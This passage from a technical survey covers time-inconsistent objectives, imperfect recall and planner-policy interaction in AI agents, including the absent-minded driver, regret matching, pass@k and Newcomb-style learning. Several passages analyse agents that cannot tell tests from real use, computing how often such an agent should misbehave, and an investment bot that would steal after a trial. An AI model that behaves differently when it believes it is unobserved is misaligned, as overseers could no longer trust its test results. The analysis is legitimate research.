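Keeping to the plan can still be wasteful. Bäuerle and Ott give an example in which two plans tie at the start, although one incurs a needless cost in the lucky half of runs. They tie because CVaR at the chosen level depends only on the unlucky half. An agent that judged its options afresh in the lucky half would avoid the cost, and it is hard to see why a designer would object.

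### How the risk level moves

One can also describe the resolute agent as changing its attitude to risk during the run. In the tree, the worst tenth of runs from A are exactly the runs that reach B, so every outcome possible at B counts and the right level to apply there is 100%. CVaR at that level is the plain average, and going left has the higher average, 0.7 against 0.

In general, the level to use in a state is the share of runs reaching that state that belong to the original tail. If the agent had started with a level of 2%, the level at B would be 20%. The worst 20% of outcomes from going left at B averages −0.5, so the agent would go right at B, as it would have planned at A. In the problem with two payouts, the level rises from 60% to 100% after a payout of 0 and falls to 20% after a payout of 10.

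This agent therefore takes more risk after bad luck and less after good luck. Gagne and Dayan say that the precommitted agent takes its risks near the bottom of the grid for the sake of its former self, and that adjusting the level in this way justifies a form of the gambler's fallacy.

Another repair is to use the moving risk level as the extra state instead of the remaining threshold. Researchers call this the dual decomposition. It is attractive because a risk level always lies between 0 and 1, while a threshold can be any number, and because a single policy that takes the current level as input might work for every starting level. Yinlam Chow and colleagues proposed an algorithm of this kind in 2015, and several later methods built on it. In 2023, Jia Lin Hau and colleagues found that this approach returns the wrong policy for some problems.

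Godbout and Durand (2025) explain why in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*. To evaluate a policy, the algorithm searches for the least favourable way to divide the tail among the next states. But the policy's action depends on the level, so giving a state a larger share of the tail can also change the action taken there. The algorithm may then miss the division that is worst for the action the agent actually takes, and overestimate the policy's value.

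Their worked example starts at a level of 50% and leads with equal probability to one of two states. In the first state, the algorithm's policy takes one action if the level is above 50% and a second action otherwise. The algorithm keeps the level at 50% and therefore plans for the second action. But with that action, the runs through this state make up the entire worst half of all runs, so the correct level there is 100%. At 100%, the policy would take the first action. No assignment of levels is consistent with both the policy and its true CVaR.

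Godbout and Durand also prove that a better algorithm can't make the idea work in general. The same problem has a third action, and each of the three is best for some range of starting levels. Starting levels of 25%, 50% and 75% all lead to a level of 50% at the first state, but each has a different best action. A policy that depends only on the state and the current level therefore can't choose the best action for all three starting levels.

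The theorem concerns policies that don't randomize, in runs of fixed length. The account of the tree still holds, because the decomposition is accurate for a given plan whose actions don't depend on the level. The change in level from 10% to 100% correctly describes what the resolute plan does, but a designer can't rely on such levels to find the plan.

### Rewards at every step and other ways of discounting

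The threshold method avoids that problem, but its learner receives no feedback until the end of a run, when the final shortfall becomes known, even if the environment gives rewards throughout.

Muni and colleagues remove this difficulty by paying the learner, at each step, for the reduction in its remaining shortfall:

new reward = max(s, 0) − max(s − r, 0).

For the agent with a starting threshold of 14, payouts of 10 and then 4 give new rewards of 10 and 4. Payouts of 10 and then 10 give the same new rewards, because the agent needs only 4 of the second payout to reach the threshold. In every run, the new rewards add up to 14 minus the final shortfall, so policies rank as before. The sum works out the same way with discounting.

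The change also helps learning converge. Bäuerle and Ott's guarantees hold for a restricted class of functions that grow without limit as the threshold grows. Muni and colleagues show that, with only bounded functions, the original update converges to a function that is zero everywhere, which is useless for choosing actions. Their version converges to the correct values from any bounded starting point. A program still has to round the thresholds to a grid, but they bound the resulting error, which shrinks as the grid gets finer.

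They report that one run of their algorithm yields policies for all risk levels. This is consistent with Godbout and Durand because the state contains a threshold, not a risk level. Agents with different starting risk levels can begin at different thresholds in the same table, and two agents that reach the same state with the same remaining threshold face the same problem.

Lim and Malik had earlier tried to save memory by learning only one predicted distribution of returns for each state and action, and using the moving threshold only to choose actions. If a unique best static policy exists that depends only on the current state, the correct predictions are enough to carry it out. Learning reached those predictions in the simple problems they tried, but whether it does so from any starting point is an open question.

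The remaining thresholds so far assume exponential discounting. Moghimi and colleagues extend the idea to other discount functions, with a running total they call the stock. After a reward r at step t, the stock changes from C to (C + r) · d(t)/d(t+1). At every step,

return from the start = d(t) · (stock + later rewards as valued at step t),

for an agent whose initial stock is 0. The agent therefore needs both the stock and the step number.

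In the gym example, paying 1 for a membership gives a stock of −1 · 2 = −2. Exercising then adds the +4 calculated earlier. Since d(1) is 1/2, the total for the whole run is ½ · (−2 + 4) = +1, the same as at the front desk. A customer who also cared about the worst cases could apply CVaR to the possible values of this total.

Moghimi and colleagues prove that backward planning on this enlarged state is optimal for a broad class of objectives, including expected utility, if runs have a known, finite length. CVaR also needs a search over the initial stock, which serves as the starting threshold. For endless runs, they propose an approximation in which the agent follows its true preferences up to some horizon and then maximizes an ordinary average with exponential discounting, and they bound the resulting loss.

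They also show that attitudes to time and risk interact. In a small grid with six possible targets, switching from exponential to hyperbolic discounting makes a risk-neutral agent choose a nearer target but makes two risk-averse agents choose a more distant one.

### Whether behaviour can reveal the type

Bäuerle and Ott's planner looks resolute to an observer who uses CVaR at the 10% level, because its choice at B is not the best one when CVaR is re-evaluated there. If the observer instead uses expected shortfall below the planner's threshold, the planner looks merely consistent, since it makes the best choice every time.

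In *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, Shapiro and Li (2026) start with a policy and construct step-by-step risk measures under which it is time-consistent. They require that no alternative action is certain to cost less at the current step. For each alternative, the construction considers only the next states in which the given policy costs no more than the alternative. It measures costs relative to the given policy and takes the highest score over all these comparisons. The given policy then scores 0 in every state, which is the lowest and therefore best score any policy can get.

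An observer who can choose the objective after seeing the behaviour can interpret a great many policies as those of a consistent replanner. A departure from fresh evaluation at the 10% level doesn't prove that the agent is resolute, since it may be following some other step-by-step objective exactly. The labels resolute, naive and sophisticated describe how a policy relates to an objective, so to apply them an observer has to know the objective from a source other than the behaviour.

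But the construction is too permissive to be a serious rival explanation. In Gagne and Dayan's tree, each payoff belongs to an end point, so it is the same whichever action led there. All the relative costs are then 0, and every policy ties. Taking the sure −4 also counts as time-consistent, because the constructed measures don't reflect the fact that going left makes the −4 certain. In the gym example, by contrast, if the costs belong to the actions, the condition rules out exercising, because going home is certain to have the lower cost at that step and the comparison excludes later benefits.

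Shapiro and Li point out that their measures depend on the given policy as well as on the probabilities of the outcomes. An observer can reasonably insist on measures that depend only on those probabilities. Among such measures that also satisfy the standard axioms for risk measures, only the expectation and the worst case can be built up exactly from step-by-step measures of the same kind, so static CVaR cannot.

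An observer with a short list of candidate objectives can sometimes tell the types of agent apart by changing where a run begins. An agent that goes right and then left in the tree may be resolute about CVaR at the 10% level, or it may maximize the average return, since that plan averages 1.87 and going right twice averages 1.80. If a run starts at B, the CVaR agent goes right, while the average-maximizer still goes left.

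## Policies that cannot remember their own past choices

The risk-averse planner can replan at every step and still keep to its original plan because it carries a threshold from one step to the next. Some agents can't carry anything forward. An agent has imperfect recall if it has lost information it once had, and a policy that chooses its action from the current observation alone loses everything else at every step. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls such policies an extreme form of imperfect recall. The loss is harmless if the current observation contains everything relevant, but it matters if two situations that require different actions look the same.

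One policy running as several copies has the same problem. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) points out that the same program may run in many places, with no copy knowing what the others have just seen or done. If we treat the copies as a single agent, that agent keeps forgetting. The paper's example is a recommendation system installed on many phones that are out of contact for a day. If its policy always picks the same item, every user sees that item and the developer learns little. The system does better if each phone picks at random.

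Forgetting can also be deliberate. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) mentions a driving assistant that must judge how skilled the human driver is but is not allowed to store information about the driver.

### The absent-minded driver

The standard example comes from Piccione and Rubinstein. A man in a bar is planning his drive home. To get home, which is worth 4, he has to leave the motorway at the second exit. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0, and if he passes both he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

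His policy therefore has only one entry, the probability p of continuing when he reaches an exit. Its expected payoff is

4·p(1 − p) + 1·p² = 4p − 3p².

Always exiting gives 0, always continuing gives 1, and tossing a coin at each exit gives 1.25. The best plan continues with probability 2/3 at each exit and gives 4/3. This driver has to randomize to get the best result, which an agent that remembers everything never has to do when it faces a problem alone.

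Now suppose he follows the best plan and reaches an exit. Every trip takes him to the first exit and two thirds of trips take him to the second, so the chance that he is at the first is 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5. He considers using a new value of p from here on. If he is at the first exit, this is worth 4p − 3p², and if he is at the second, it is worth 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. On average, it is worth

0.6·(4p − 3p²) + 0.4·(4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p².

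This is highest at p = 1/3, where it is 1.8. Keeping p at 2/3 is worth only 1.6, so he wants to change his plan.

Piccione and Rubinstein call this a paradox. When the driver reaches an exit, he has learned nothing new, because he knew in the bar that he would reach one, and his preferences haven't changed. On one principle, he therefore has no reason to re-examine a plan that was optimal. On another, he should always maximize his expected payoff given his current beliefs, which means changing the plan.

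Changing the plan would lower the driver's average payoff. If he continues with probability 1/3 at every exit, he gets an average of 1. He would want to change that rule too, because he would now be at the first exit with probability 3/4 and would prefer to continue with probability 1/2. The only rule he wouldn't want to change after this kind of reconsideration is to continue with probability 4/9, which has an average payoff of about 1.19.

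The proof that a fresh choice can't beat the original plan fails here because it requires that the agent be able to change its action at one point and act as before everywhere else. The driver's policy has a single entry for both exits, so it can't change the action at one without changing it at the other.

### One exit or both

Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), replied that the considerations in the bar and on the road do differ, but that there is no inconsistency. In their view, the driver at an exit controls only what he does there. He should take his behaviour at the other exit as given, whatever he does now. If he follows the best plan otherwise, then

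- exiting now is worth 3/5·0 + 2/5·4 = 8/5, and
- continuing now is worth 3/5·(1/3·4 + 2/3·1) + 2/5·1 = 8/5.

He is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that an optimal plan passes this test in every problem of this kind. But they don't consider the test decisive. They find some appeal in both assumptions about what a change of mind affects, and regard neither as valid everywhere.

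The driver who wants to switch to 1/3 is a naive chooser, and the driver who changes only his present choice is a sophisticated one. In this case, the sophisticated driver can accept the resolute driver's plan, but the naive driver rejects it.

The naive driver also, oddly, expects the new rule to govern any later exit but uses the old rule to work out how likely he is to have passed an earlier one. If whatever changes his mind at this exit would also have changed it at the earlier one, he should apply the new rule to both. He then compares whole trips, which are worth 4p − 3p², and again prefers p = 2/3.

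Tewolde and colleagues discuss both ways of making the calculation coherent. Under *causal decision theory*, the agent assumes that its present choice has no effect on its choices at other points that look the same. Under *evidential decision theory*, it treats its present choice as evidence that it chooses alike at all of them. The causal version goes with beliefs formed by counting visits, which gives the 3/5 above, and the evidential version goes with beliefs formed by counting whole runs.

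An agent that can't remember its past choices can lose money if it estimates probabilities by counting trips but judges each bet on its own, as an example from Piccione and Rubinstein shows. A coin decides whether a traveller passes one checkpoint or two identical ones, and at the second he doesn't remember the first. Each checkpoint offers a bet that pays $1.10 if the trip has only one checkpoint and loses $1 otherwise. A traveller who counts trips puts the chance of a one-checkpoint trip at 1/2 and, judging each bet on its own, accepts. He loses an average of 45 cents per trip because he accepts twice on the longer trips. He would have refused if he had counted visits, which puts the chance at 1/3, or if he had counted trips and noticed that accepting once means accepting every time.

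For a program that replans, the assumption that only the present choice changes is usually false, because the same code with the same inputs makes the same choice at both exits. Suppose the driver has a perfect evaluator for single choices, based on the best plan. Exiting and continuing tie at 8/5, and a planner that always breaks ties the same way gets either 0 or 1.

Retraining the evaluator on this behaviour doesn't help. Exiting now scores higher, by 2 to 1, if the agent always continues, but continuing now scores higher, by 4 to 0, if it always exits. The agent can accept the plan of continuing with probability 2/3, but it can't recover that probability by picking the option with the higher score, so something has to store it.

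### What gradient training finds

Whole-policy training would store p = 2/3. The slope of 4p − 3p² is 4 − 6p, so gradient training raises p when it is below 2/3 and lowers it when it is above.

This slope can also be calculated from the individual choices. At the first exit, continuing is worth 4 − 3p more than exiting. At the second, which the driver reaches with probability p, continuing is worth 3 less. Weighting the second value by p and adding it to the first gives (4 − 3p) − 3p = 4 − 6p. The slope is therefore zero exactly when a driver who can change only one choice, and doesn't know which, is indifferent between continuing and exiting.

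Tewolde and colleagues prove that, in general, a policy is an equilibrium of single changes, in the causal sense, if and only if it is a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker point of the score measured from the start. At such a point, no small permitted change in the probabilities raises the score to first order, so gradient methods stop there. Such an equilibrium always exists, because the best policy is one.

The best policy is much harder to find. With perfect recall, an algorithm can find it in time that grows polynomially with the size of the decision tree. With imperfect recall the problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for all cases would also solve many other problems that have no known fast method. Tewolde and colleagues show that the problem remains NP-hard for trees only three steps deep in which every decision point looks the same. It is also NP-hard for agents that never meet the same-looking decision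 twice in a run but forget other things. The problem is hard because the score can be almost any polynomial in the policy's probabilities, and polynomials can have many separate peaks.

By contrast, Tewolde and colleagues note that an algorithm can find an equilibrium of single changes to moderate precision in polynomial time, but the equilibrium may be bad. In their example, an agent chooses left or right twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. Going right both times yields 2, going left both times yields 1, and anything else yields 0. Left-left is an equilibrium because changing either choice alone reduces the payoff from 1 to 0. It remains an equilibrium however large the payoff for right-right is, so there is no limit to how much worse than the best policy an equilibrium can be.

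The worst case isn't typical, however. Let λ be the payoff for right-right, and suppose training starts from random probabilities of going right at each point. Small gradient steps end at left-left only if the two probabilities add up to less than 2/(λ + 1). In this example, a larger λ makes left-left worse relative to right-right, but it also makes training less likely to end there. Training ends at left-left from about 22% of starting points when λ is 2, and from about 1 in 5,000 when λ is 100.

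In other problems, most starting points lead to a poor score. Tewolde and colleagues construct a family of problems in which the score depends on a high power of a single probability, as when success requires the same action many times in a row and the agent can't count. In one of these problems, the best score is 8.1, but about 89% of starting points lead to a score of 0.1. Raising the power can bring the share of bad starting points arbitrarily close to 100%.

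A policy that no single change can improve need not even be a local peak. In a simplified version of an example from Tewolde and colleagues, an agent faces two points that look the same, and gets 5 for going left at the first and right at the second. It can also quit at either point and get 0. If it always quits, changing one choice gains nothing, so every slope is zero. But splitting its choices evenly between left and right would give 5/4 on average. In this case, a small random push would be enough to get training moving again.

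This weakens the proposed match between whole-policy training and resolute choice. Gradient training aims for the highest score as measured from the start, but convergence guarantees only that changing any single choice would not raise that score. An agent that chose step by step and took its other choices as given could meet the same condition. The gym customer could also get stuck, despite remembering everything, but starting some runs at the neglected state fixed that. With imperfect recall, this fix no longer works in general. In the example with left and right, training visits both decision points in every run and can still settle on left-left.

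*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) shows that equilibria are reasonably good in problems with a reference plan that is useful even when only partly adopted. This usefulness is measured by switching a current policy to the reference plan at one decision point at a time and averaging the resulting scores. If, for every current policy, the average is at least λ times the best possible score minus μ times the current one, then every equilibrium in the evidential sense achieves at least λ/(1 + μ) of the best score, or half when λ and μ are both 1. For agents that never meet the same-looking decision twice in a run, the guarantee also covers equilibria in the causal sense.

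Berker and colleagues also measure how much reward an agent loses by forgetting, supposing that it finds its best policy. In one example, an agent must go left n/2 times and then right n/2 times to get a reward of 1, and its memory resets after each step. An agent with memory would always succeed, but this one can do no better than toss a fair coin at each step, which succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ, or about 1 in 1,000 for ten steps. The agent could avoid this loss entirely by observing the step number, the same remedy that made a resolute policy possible in the Delay problem.

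They prove that forgetting can only lower the best achievable score of an agent acting alone if the agent meets decisions in the same run that it can't tell apart, or if it has to respond to chance events. Otherwise, it can fix a sequence of actions in advance and doesn't need to remember anything.

### A benchmark of 61 problems

Most work on imperfect recall has used examples small enough to solve by hand. Tewolde and colleagues built the first benchmark of larger examples, with 61 decision trees ranging from 86 to about 23 million nodes. Some are randomly generated. In others, an agent searches for suitable candidates, such as blood donors, but has to forget everyone it finds unsuitable. Tewolde and colleagues compare this to a game of Battleship in which the player forgets every miss.

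The remaining problems model tests of an agent that can't tell a test from real use. In a small example, the agent gets 10 for misbehaving in real use, 1 for behaving well there, and nothing if it misbehaves in a test. A first test happens with probability 4/5, and if it does, a second follows with the same probability. An agent that could recognize the tests would get 10 every time. Without that ability, always behaving well gets 1 and always misbehaving gets 2 on average. The best policy is to behave well about 55% of the time, which averages about 2.4. Gradient training finds this policy unless the agent's initial chance of behaving well is below about 2%, in which case the agent learns to always misbehave.

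The benchmark compares Gurobi, a commercial solver that searches for the best policy overall and can prove that it has found it, with methods that look only for equilibria of single changes. Projected gradient descent is the method from the gym example, and AMSGrad is a variant that adapts its step sizes. For every action at every decision point, regret matching keeps a running total of how much better that action would have done than the current mixture. It then chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. It became known through poker-playing programs and has no step size to tune. A variant called RM+ resets negative totals to zero.

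| Method | Converged | Found the best score of any method |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Projected gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| AMSGrad | 98.4% | 60.7% |
| Regret matching | 83.6% | 70.5% |
| RM+ | 90.2% | 70.5% |

Most runs had a limit of four hours. Gurobi finished only on small problems. AMSGrad converged most often, but it was tried with 27 different settings and only the best counted. Projected gradient descent had four settings. Regret matching needed no such tuning and was often much faster. On a testing problem with 4 million nodes, RM+ took 7 minutes and projected gradient descent took 45.

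On the testing and candidate-search problems that Gurobi finished, the local methods found equally good policies, so the danger of very bad equilibria seems small in these problems, at least at sizes where the optimum is known. The results on the random problems are less reassuring. On one with 42,000 nodes, Gurobi had reached a score of 0.69 when its time ran out, compared with 0.65 for regret matching and 0.55 for projected gradient descent. For the largest trees, nobody knows how far the best policies found are from the optimum.

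Regret matching doesn't always find a good policy either. In one problem given by Tewolde and colleagues, its first step is so large that it lands on the worst possible policy and stays there. In another, it finds the best policy, while gradient descent stops at a poor one.

### Several tries at one question

A language model that answers the same question several times is in a similar position to the driver if it uses the same policy each time and generates each answer without seeing the others. Developers often count the model as successful if at least one of k answers is right, a measure called pass@k.

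Suppose the model has two tries and two candidate answers, of which exactly one is right. Answer A is right with probability 60% and answer B with probability 40%. If the model gives A with probability q on each try, it misses a correct A with probability (1 − q)² and a correct B with probability q². Its chance of success is therefore

0.6·[1 − (1 − q)²] + 0.4·[1 − q²] = 0.4 + 1.2q − q².

The best value of q is 0.6, which gives a success rate of 76%. An evaluator that scores each answer alone gives A 0.6 and B 0.4, so an agent that picks the higher-scoring answer answers A twice and succeeds 60% of the time. A model that remembered its first answer would give the other one next and always succeed.

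A better evaluator could score an answer by the chance that at least one of the two tries is right. With q at 0.6, A would score 0.6 + 0.4·0.4 = 0.76 and B would score 0.4 + 0.6·0.6 = 0.76. The options tie, as they did for the driver. If the evaluator instead treated the other try as certain to be A, B would score 1 and A would score 0.6. Both tries would then pick B, and the chance of success would fall to 40%.

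Gradient training on the two-try score does not have this problem. The slope is 1.2 − 2q, which is zero at q = 0.6, so training settles there. With ten tries, the best q is about 0.51 and success rises to 99.9%, while always answering A still gives 60%. However, each answer becomes less reliable. A policy trained for two tries is the wrong one for a user who asks once, because at q = 0.6 a single try is right only 52% of the time.

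### Environments that predict the policy

Forgetting can help an agent when others know its policy. In an example from Berker and colleagues, a customer can try out an investment bot before trusting it with money. If the bot remembers whether the trial is over, it would behave well during the trial and then steal the money, so the customer doesn't invest. A bot that can't tell the trial from real use has reason to behave well in both, because misbehaving would probably get it caught in the trial. The customer therefore trusts it, and both end up better off.

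Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study learning in environments that respond directly to the policy as well as to the actions it produces. In one of their examples, other drivers cut in front of a self-driving car more often if they know that cars of its type always give way. What happens when a car with a reputation for aggression drives carefully for a day is therefore little evidence of how a policy of careful driving would turn out.

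The name comes from Newcomb's problem. In Bell and colleagues' version, an agent may take only a closed box, or that box and an open one containing 5. A predictor has read the agent's policy and has put 10 in the closed box with a probability equal to the policy's chance x of taking only that box. For any fixed x, taking both boxes is worth 5 more. But the policy as a whole is worth

x·10x + (1 − x)·(5 + 10x) = 5 + 5x,

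so the best policy always takes only the closed box and gets 10.

Bell and colleagues study value-based learners, which estimate a score for each action from experience and increasingly take the highest-scoring action. They prove that if such a learner settles on a policy, and its scores are accurate for that policy, the policy must be *ratifiable*, meaning it takes only actions that are best given that the agent has that policy. The condition resembles the one for a sophisticated chooser, except that predictions in the environment now depend on the policy too. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy takes both boxes, so the learner can't settle on the best policy.

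The theorem assumes that the learner's scores are accurate even for actions it has stopped taking, which normally requires it to keep trying every action. If it explores less, it only has to be indifferent among the actions it still takes. A learner that no longer tries taking both boxes could therefore settle on taking only one.

If the environment's response varies smoothly with the policy, a ratifiable policy always exists, but a learner may not reach it. In the Death in Damascus problem, an agent trying to avoid Death chooses between two cities. Death has already predicted the agent's policy and gone to one of them. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, is to choose each city half the time. A common type of learner takes its top-scoring action except when it occasionally explores at random. Because it never mixes evenly between the cities, its policy never settles.

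Learners that randomize more smoothly can also fail. Bell and colleagues construct a three-action problem in which the only ratifiable policy chooses each action with equal probability, but a learner close to that policy tends to move away from it. They prove that the learner's policy almost surely never converges.

Training the whole policy with the standard policy-gradient formula ends at taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, even though the policy's value rises with x. The formula leaves out the environment's probabilities on the assumption that they don't depend on the policy, but here they do. With the predictor's setup held fixed, taking only the closed box is worth 5 less than taking both, so the formula gives a slope in x of −5, while the true slope is +5. To get the right sign, an engineer has to include the predictor's response. One way is to run two slightly different policies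 many times each, letting the predictor read whichever is being run, and move toward the one with the higher average payoff.

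## What happens when run-time planning overrides a trained policy

Many agents have both a trained policy and a run-time planner. The policy suggests actions, a learned evaluator estimates how well things will go after each one, and the planner compares the options at each step and may override the policy. This often works well, but two parts that work on their own can also combine into an agent that does worse than either.

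### A resolute policy with a planner on top

Suppose training has produced a policy for a gym customer, who buys a membership and then exercises. An engineer fits an evaluator to this policy's runs and adds a planner that takes the action with the highest score. The evaluator counts delays from the state it is scoring.

At the front desk, buying scores +1 and going home scores 0, so the planner makes the same choice as the policy and the customer buys. One step later, exercising scores −1 and leaving scores 0, so the planner overrides the policy and the customer goes home. The run is worth −1 as judged from the start.

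The policy alone would have earned +1. The planner, with an evaluator fitted to its own runs, would have gone home at once and earned 0. The combined agent does worse than both because its evaluator scores each action as if the trained policy will choose the later ones, but the planner then chooses differently. Every score is correct for the trained policy, since buying is worth +1 to an agent that will then exercise.

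Searching deeper wouldn't help. A planner at the front desk that searched through both steps, measuring delays from there, would also value buying and exercising at +1. It would need to predict its next choice using the weights it will have when it makes that choice.

The engineer can repair the agent by having the planner keep the front-desk weights. Exercising then scores +2 after the purchase, so the planner doesn't override the policy and the customer gets +1. Alternatively, the engineer can refit the evaluator to what the combined agent does, in which case the customer goes home at once and gets 0.

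The unrepaired agent meets Skalse and Abate's definition of a naive policy, but only because the trained policy is also the plan that looks best at the front desk. An agent of this kind assumes that it will follow the trained policy from the next step on, so whether it is naive depends on that policy. If the trained policy had always gone home, the evaluator would have scored buying at −1, and the planner would have stayed away from the gym.

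### A similar mismatch in simulated control

A related problem occurs in robot control without any change of preference. Model predictive control (MPC) simulates many short sequences of actions, uses a learned evaluator to estimate what follows each one, carries out the first action of the best sequence, and starts again. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a mismatch when such a planner collects the training data. The evaluator learns from the planner's actions, but its training targets require estimates for the actions of a separate policy network.

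*A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) traces the mismatch to training the two parts separately. Training moves the policy toward a nearby peak in the evaluator's scores, which need not be the peak the planner finds. When the peaks differ, the evaluator has to score actions on which it has little data.

*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* measures the effect by adding MPC to MR.Q, an agent that normally acts on its learned policy. The evaluator then overestimated the agent's returns in nearly every environment, and performance got worse.

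Under exponential discounting, a planner with an exact model and exact scores for the policy can't lower the return by switching to higher-scoring actions. The agent's return would be at least as high as the evaluator's estimate for the policy, so the evaluator could only underestimate that return. Overestimation therefore points to errors in the scores or the model, whereas the gym customer loses even though both are exact.

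*TD-M(PC)²* (2025) explains why these errors can last. An agent that takes the highest-scoring action will try an overrated action, receive less than predicted, and correct the score. When a planner is in control, the agent may never enter the poor regions its undertrained policy would have led it to, so the errors there remain.

The usual remedy is to bring the policy closer to the planner. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) lists several ways to do this. One keeps the policy near the planner's recorded behaviour, another imitates the planner and refreshes old examples by planning again, and a third gives more weight to imitating actions with high estimated value. This removes a source of error for a robot with a consistent objective, but for the gym customer it also changes which plan the agent carries out.

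### Retraining the policy on the planner's choices

Suppose the engineer retrains the gym customer's policy to imitate the planner, refits the evaluator to the new policy, and repeats.

| Round | Policy | Evaluator's score for buying | What the planner does | Return from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buys, then exercises | +1 | Buys, then goes home | −1 |
| 2 | Buys, then goes home | −1 | Goes home at once | 0 |
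| 3 | Goes home at once | −1 | Goes home at once | 0 |

After one round of retraining, the agent behaves as a sophisticated chooser and no longer wastes money on memberships. But the engineer started with a policy worth +1, and retraining has replaced it. An engineer who looked only at the combined agent's returns would see them rise from −1 to 0 and might conclude that the loop had worked.

The evaluator must be refitted too. If the policy learns to imitate the planner but the evaluator keeps its old scores, the agent will go on buying memberships and leaving. Old data can have the same effect for a while. If a share f of the stored runs with a purchase end in exercise, the average score for buying is 2f − 1, which is positive as long as more than half of them do. If the store starts with 1,000 purchase runs that all ended in exercise, the agent would waste about 1,000 memberships before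 it stopped buying them.

*Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (Huang and Nguyen-Huu, 2015) studies a loop of this kind for agents that decide when to stop. In one example, a smoker has a known date of death. The cost of quitting grows by about 65% a year, and a smoker who never quits bears the cost at death instead. Hyperbolic discounting halves a cost that is a year away, so the discounted cost of quitting in a year is always lower than the cost of quitting now, at 1.65/2 = 0.82 times as much. The naive smoker therefore keeps putting it off and never quits.

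Suppose the smoker foresees this. With r years left, waiting means bearing the cost at death, which is worth e^(r/2)/(1 + r) times the cost of quitting today. This ratio is more than 1 if r is above about 2.5, so a smoker with more time than that quits at once, and one with less carries on smoking. Repeating this reasoning doesn't change the result.

Huang and Nguyen-Huu prove that, under certain conditions, repeating this reasoning leads to an equilibrium policy. Different starting policies can lead to different equilibria, so the policy a designer trains first may still matter after the loop has replaced it. The gym problem, however, has only one equilibrium.

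### When search and imitation settle

DeepMind's AlphaZero made the loop of search and imitation famous in 2017, when it learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. A neural network guided the search that selected its moves. The network then learned to predict both those moves and the winner of each game, which improved the next round of searches.

Such a loop settles on a policy even if the objective isn't time-consistent, provided that scores are exact, ties are broken by a fixed rule and runs have bounded length. As in Hu and Zhou's stopping problems, each round corrects at least one more decision, working back from the final one. Time consistency affects which policy the loop reaches. In chess, where a win is worth the same at every move, it reaches optimal play, while in the gym problem it reaches the sophisticated policy.

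For an agent acting alone with a time-consistent objective, the policy-improvement theorem guarantees that no round makes the policy worse. The gym customer's loop has no such guarantee, because a change that is better when judged by the customer's later weights can be worse when judged by the weights they had at the front desk.

If there is no last decision, the loop may never settle. It alternates in Cao and Wang's two-state example, which is a case of procrastination. Staying in a bad state carries a penalty of 2 per step, and leaving it for good carries a penalty of 6 in the step when the agent leaves. A penalty one step away counts for half, and after that the weight falls by only 1 or 2% a step.

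- If the evaluator expects the agent to leave at the next step, it puts the future cost of staying at about 3. Leaving now would add 4 to the present cost, so the planner stays.
- After imitation and refitting, the evaluator expects the agent to leave only about 1% of the time at each step. It now puts the future cost of staying at about 51, so the planner leaves at once.
- The next refit brings the future cost back to about 3, and the cycle starts again.

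In the only equilibrium, the policy leaves with a probability slightly below one half at each step. Full imitation of the planner fails, but a loop that moved the policy only slightly toward the planner's choice in each round can succeed. It would end up near the equilibrium probability, because the planner chooses to leave when the policy's probability of leaving is too low and to stay when it is too high.

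*Policy Iteration Achieves Regularized Equilibrium under Time Inconsistency* proves that policy iteration converges for a broad class of problems with a fixed end date and a bonus for randomness. The proof shows that the values from successive rounds get closer together at an exponential rate, because it can't rely on values rising from round to round and the final values aren't known in advance. Unlike an earlier result for one investment problem, this one doesn't require a starting policy near the equilibrium. It does assume that the agent's actions affect the direction the state moves but not how random the movement is.

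### Language-model agents that plan once or at every step

An agent built on a language model can write out a complete plan and follow it, or decide on one action at a time. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 compare these designs or similar ones. In all of them the agent has the same goal throughout a run, such as a correct answer or a high final score. In principle, then, nothing should make a fresh choice conflict with the original plan, and differences in performance must have other causes.

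In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) gave four models questions that require a series of calls to search tools or databases. One version of each agent wrote all its calls in advance and planned again only when a call failed. The other chose each call after seeing the result of the previous one. Both versions had the same tools, the same worked examples and almost the same instructions.

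Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, the step-by-step version was more accurate in 9 and the full-plan version in 11. In 15 of the 20, the difference was less than 3 percentage points. The step-by-step version read between 1.3 and 4.7 times as many tokens (units of text) because it had to reread its instructions before every call. For most of these combinations, the two versions therefore differ mainly in how much computation they use.

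Gemini-3-Flash was an exception. On one dataset it answered 74.9% of questions correctly with a full plan and 57.7% step by step. The step-by-step version repeated an identical call in 35.8% of questions, while the full-plan version never did. Otani and colleagues suspect that having to write out the whole remaining plan after a failure leads the model to change its approach. The repeated calls look like poor evaluation of the next step and may be a weakness specific to that model. On another dataset, Qwen3-235B did better step by step, scoring 61.5% compared with 51.7% with a full plan.

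In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) varied how often Llama-3.3-70B planned. The model played Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and searched for a target in a graph it could only partly see. Across 100 runs of each task, it either never planned, planned at every step, or planned once every few steps. Performance peaked at an intermediate frequency in both tasks.

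The amount of computation used can't explain this peak, because the scores don't include it. Some replanning helps because an old plan becomes less useful as the agent discovers more. Paglieri and colleagues point to instability as the reason constant replanning hurts. In the graph task, the agent that planned at every step retraced its path most often.

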